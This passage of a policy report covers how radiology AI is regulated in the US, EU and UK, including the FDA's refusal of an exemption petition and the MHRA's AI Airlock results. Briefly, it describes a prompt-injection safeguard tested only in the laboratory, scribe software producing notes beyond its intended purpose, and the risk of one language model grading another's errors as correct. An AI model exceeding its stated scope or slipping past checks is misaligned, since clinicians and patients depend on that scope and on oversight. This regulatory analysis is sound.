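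RSNA disputed the assumption that clearance of one product is evidence that a company's next product will be good. A company may be good at mammography software and still build a poor lung nodule detector, because the images, patients and typical errors are different. It added that failures in radiology software often go unnoticed, so without review before sale there would be almost no independent check of the evidence. Dataset shift strengthens RSNA's argument, since even an unchanged product can perform well in one hospital and badly in another.

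The American College of Radiology took a position in between. It worried that the exemption would shift the work of checking products to hospitals, and that small practices would have to rely on the maker's assurances. It also noted that exempt products would have no 510(k) summary. Despite their gaps, these summaries are the main public source on American devices and the basis of the college's own catalogue. If the FDA granted the petition, the college wanted public model cards, published monitoring results and compulsory participation in an independent registry. The college's own registry, Assess-AI, would be an obvious candidate.

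The college took a position close to the makers' when it suggested that the FDA could drop the requirement to show better reader performance, and rely on tests of the software alone, if use of the software were limited to people qualified to read images. The experiments on automation bias count against this, because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

### The FDA's refusal

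The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, with less than three weeks to spare. When it considers an exemption, it generally asks four things:

1. Is the device type free of a significant history of false claims or inherent risks?
2. Does everyone know which characteristics make the device safe and effective?
3. Would users notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or would such a change add little risk?
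4. Would changes be unlikely to move the device into another class?

On the third question, which was central, the petition said that radiologists readily detect harmful changes by looking at the images or through routine testing. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the FDA's reply that the true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has contributed to a mistake. A doctor looking at a flagged mammogram often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. The petition's safeguards depended on incident reports and audits, which miss so many errors for the same reason.

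The FDA also rejected the idea that a clearance proves a company's general competence. It said that marking a lesion and scoring one the radiologist has already found are different tasks that need different tests. Experience with one does not guarantee that a company will collect suitable cases or choose a sound reference standard for the other. Under the petition, the FDA would also have had no way to evaluate each company's post-market plan, so companies would have judged the risk of their products and the adequacy of their precautions themselves.

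Its most telling evidence came from its own files. The FDA looked at all the 510(k)s it had cleared under one product code for this kind of software over several years. It had put every one of them on hold, in each case for reasons that included deficiencies in the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software. (Harrison.ai's account says that testing was the reason "in most cases" and refers to all applications filed, but Carey's report of the letter is more specific.)

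A hold pauses the review until the maker answers the FDA's questions, which it has up to 180 days to do. Every product in the sample later reached the market, so the makers must have satisfied the FDA. The figure doesn't show how serious the faults were. They could have been as minor as a missing confidence interval or as serious as a test set with almost no small nodules. Neither Carey nor Harrison.ai gives the number of products or a breakdown of the faults.

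The company instead argues from the same figure that if even experienced makers fail every time, something may be wrong with the requirements. Unclear guidance would produce the same pattern, but that would not support the petition, because experienced makers who cannot predict what counts as adequate testing are poorly placed to certify their own testing. The FDA could settle much of the argument by publishing how often a hold led to a new test, a narrower claim or a different threshold, and how often it led only to better paperwork.

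Harrison.ai has suggested something similar. It says the FDA tracks withdrawn and rejected applications but not the findings that companies drop in response to the FDA's comments, which Harrison.ai calls "invisible self-censorship". Counting dropped findings would show how common they are, but not whether American patients lost useful functions or were protected from bad ones.

The FDA recommended change control plans and early discussions with its reviewers instead of the exemption. A change control plan reduces the number of submissions but not the cost of gathering evidence. Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone, accept more data from other countries, and count time saved as a benefit in its own right. The request on foreign data looks the most promising, because years of use abroad could supply enough cases to measure accuracy on rare findings, provided that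 hospitals recorded the true diagnoses and the patients and scanners resembled American ones.

### The European dispute over the AI Act

The main argument in Europe is about the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which are due to start applying to medical devices in August 2028, in addition to the device regulations (the MDR and IVDR). Under a pending proposal, these requirements would not bind manufacturers directly and would apply only as far as the EU wrote them into the rules under those regulations.

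MedTech Europe, the medical device makers' trade association, objects to duplication between the two laws. It has a good case where they overlap, as on risk management, because documenting the same tests again in different legal wording adds work but no evidence.

The TÜV association, which represents German inspection companies, opposes taking devices out of the Act. Removing them would most affect the duties on data and automatic logs. For the network that graded the severity of COVID-19 by breathing tubes, an assessor could demand an analysis of bias in the training images under Article 10 of the Act, but under the MDR alone would have to argue that the state of the art requires one. Without logs, someone investigating a missed cancer might be unable to establish which version of the software read the X-ray.

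Both associations have a financial interest, since makers pay for assessments and some TÜV companies run notified bodies. The merits of ending the Act's duties for devices depend largely on timing. Patients would lose little if new device rules on data and logging took effect the same day, but if the duties ended first, the gap in these requirements could last for years.

Parliament and Council have not yet adopted the proposal. Meanwhile, the Commission could use its new power to limit duplicate requirements. Limiting the overlapping duties while keeping those on data and logs would address much of the industry's complaint without taking medical devices out of the AI Act.

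### The British commission

Britain has gone further in reconsidering its whole system. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility, post-market* reports that 61% found the clinical evidence requirements insufficient and 65% wanted more post-market surveillance.

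The headline figure hides a disagreement about what is wrong. The commission also asked whether the framework was too loose or too restrictive.

| Respondents | Somewhat or too loose | Somewhat or too restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | 77% | – |
| Health professionals | 52% | 37% |
| Healthcare providers | 38% | 48% |
| Industry | – | 65% |

People who answer a government consultation are not a random sample, so these percentages do not measure national opinion. The two complaints can both be right. A maker that classifies its own software as class I faces no outside check, while a maker whose software is in a higher class may wait months for permission to release an update that makes it safer.

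The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The main one is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a new product under close supervision and tight limits, and the maker would get fuller authorisation once the product had performed well. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life, a public search tool for safety information and incidents, and stronger enforcement, including fines.

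Many AI products are in class I, the lowest-risk class, solely because their makers declared that they belong there. The commission thinks some of them need more than registration before use. It also wants contracts between makers and healthcare providers to spell out what each side will do to control risks, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden.

Britain's staged authorisation plan and the Harrison.ai petition would both let makers gather some evidence after sale instead of before it. The petition would have let a maker sell its software immediately to any hospital with a training programme, whereas under the British plan the regulator would keep control over where the product is used, and the maker would have to earn wider use.

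Under the plan, five breast screening centres that each find 30 cancers a year would still take about 11 months to collect the 139 cancers needed for a reasonably precise sensitivity figure, and longer to learn which cancers the software had missed. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, said the real test is whether the NHS has the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI at scale. Most of the digital tools in the survey had no documented assurance, which suggests that many trusts do not yet have these resources.

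The government has promised a response but has not accepted the recommendations. The draft device regulations already include one change, change control plans, but only for products that an approved body assesses. Makers of class I software and most laboratory tests, including PANProfiler, could not use them.

### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA has also tested its rules on real products through its AI Airlock programme. Companies work with the regulator in simulations, on computers and in hospitals, and the software's test output does not affect patients' care. Four products completed the pilot, and seven of 51 applicants took part in the second phase, which ended in March 2026. The companies volunteered and largely ran their own tests, so the results are better evidence of gaps in the rules than of how safe AI products are in general.

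Some problems appeared only in live use. In the pilot, the company Newton's Tree tested a monitoring system at two hospitals, using 180 reports. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) says that staff at one hospital relied too heavily on the AI tool. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and experience all contributed. A test on recorded cases could not have found this over-reliance, and an audit of the tool's accuracy would probably have missed it too. Two hospitals are too few to show how common the problem is.

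MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a safeguard that worked in the laboratory but made no significant difference in practice. The safeguard was part of TORTUS, software that listens to consultations and writes clinical notes. The company designed it to stop people from manipulating the software with hostile instructions and tested it with such instructions, but real doctors were not trying to manipulate the software. A second safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. A reviewer who saw only the laboratory results would have had no reason to rate the two safeguards differently.

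Pathology software raised a different question, about who sets the reference standard. Octopath's software counts dividing cells on tissue slides, and reportedly found 32% more of them than pathologists did. Molecular staining suggested that a high proportion of the software's detections were real. Suppose the software finds every cell that the pathologists found, plus 32 more for every 100. Measured against the pathologists' counts, its PPV is 100 / 132 = 76%. If all the extra cells are real, its PPV is 100% and the pathologists missed about a quarter of the cells. A regulator that insists on using pathologists as the reference would then penalise the software for correctly finding cells they missed.

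The programme also showed how little guidance exists on updates. Panakeia, the maker of PANProfiler, compared two versions of its software. The newer one was trained on better-checked data and performed better, but its purpose and risk class were the same. The company still could not tell from current guidance whether the update counted as a significant change. Another participant, DeepX, which makes software for triaging skin lesions, showed that removing a clinician's confirmation step can completely change the risk to patients, even though the network stays the same.

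### Foundation models and drafted reports

Regulators can assess some products built on foundation models with existing methods. DeepHealth's chest X-ray software is built on one, but it marks suspected abnormalities as older detection tools do, so a reader study can test it in the same way. Software that produces free text is harder to assess because the maker can't list every possible output.

TORTUS is a useful example even though it does not read images. In Britain, software that suggests a diagnosis is usually a medical device, while software that only transcribes or summarises consultations for a clinician to review is not. Testing in the Airlock found signs of output beyond the product's stated purpose in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards, and in 20% with them. The software can therefore go from being an office tool to being a medical device without any change to its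 code, and a disclaimer in the manual does not prevent this.

Every framework compared here starts from the product's intended use. If a fifth of a product's notes may fall outside that use, testing only the intended use misses some of what clinicians will read.

Software that drafts radiology reports has this problem as well as the older one of interpreting images accurately. A draft can omit a fracture, invent a nodule or describe a real one on the wrong side. Counting each mistake as one error would give a minor anatomical slip the same weight as a missed cancer. Experts who advised the MHRA preferred a measure that combines how often errors happen with how serious they are. They also wanted to compare the software with current practice, since clinicians could not promise more than 99% accuracy in their own notes.

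One technique reduces invented statements by making the model base its answers on trusted documents. In the Airlock pilot, AutoMedica tested its software on 436 medical questions. With the technique, the software produced no invented statements, while a baseline model produced them 23 times. This result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. The technique also suits questions about written guidelines better than X-rays, because no trusted document records what a new image shows.

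Testing at scale is another obstacle because checking thousands of drafted reports by hand is expensive. Developers are therefore tempted to use a second language model to mark them. The MHRA explored this with Philips, using 4,000 artificial radiology reports written by a language model. It warned that both models may make the same errors, so the second could mark the first's errors as correct. Radiologists would at least have to mark a random sample to show how far the automatic marks on the rest can be trusted.

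American regulators have not settled how to review software that drafts reports. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 84 of them through the 510(k) route. The first report-drafting products may struggle to find the predicate that this route requires. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced a Breakthrough Designation for its drafting software, in addition to the three it already held for CT products. The company must still find an acceptable way to prove that the drafts are good enough.

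The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI reopened the question of whether the existing regulatory routes are adequate for it. RAPS had earlier reported that the makers' association AdvaMed considered current regulations sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the traditional evaluation before sale needed significant changes. AdvaMed is right that the FDA already has the power to demand evidence. The Airlock results support the college on what that evidence should include, because the tests that makers would run first did not predict how the software behaved with real users.

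All these products rely on a clinician to correct the draft, and that safeguard may weaken as the software improves. TORTUS had a precision score of 0.989 in real use, and participants in the MHRA's workshops expected doctors to check such reliable notes less carefully over time. They suggested monitoring how long clinicians spend on a draft and how much they edit. A hospital could collect both figures automatically, but they wouldn't show whether a draft approved in ten seconds went unread or needed no changes. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of the approved reports with the images.
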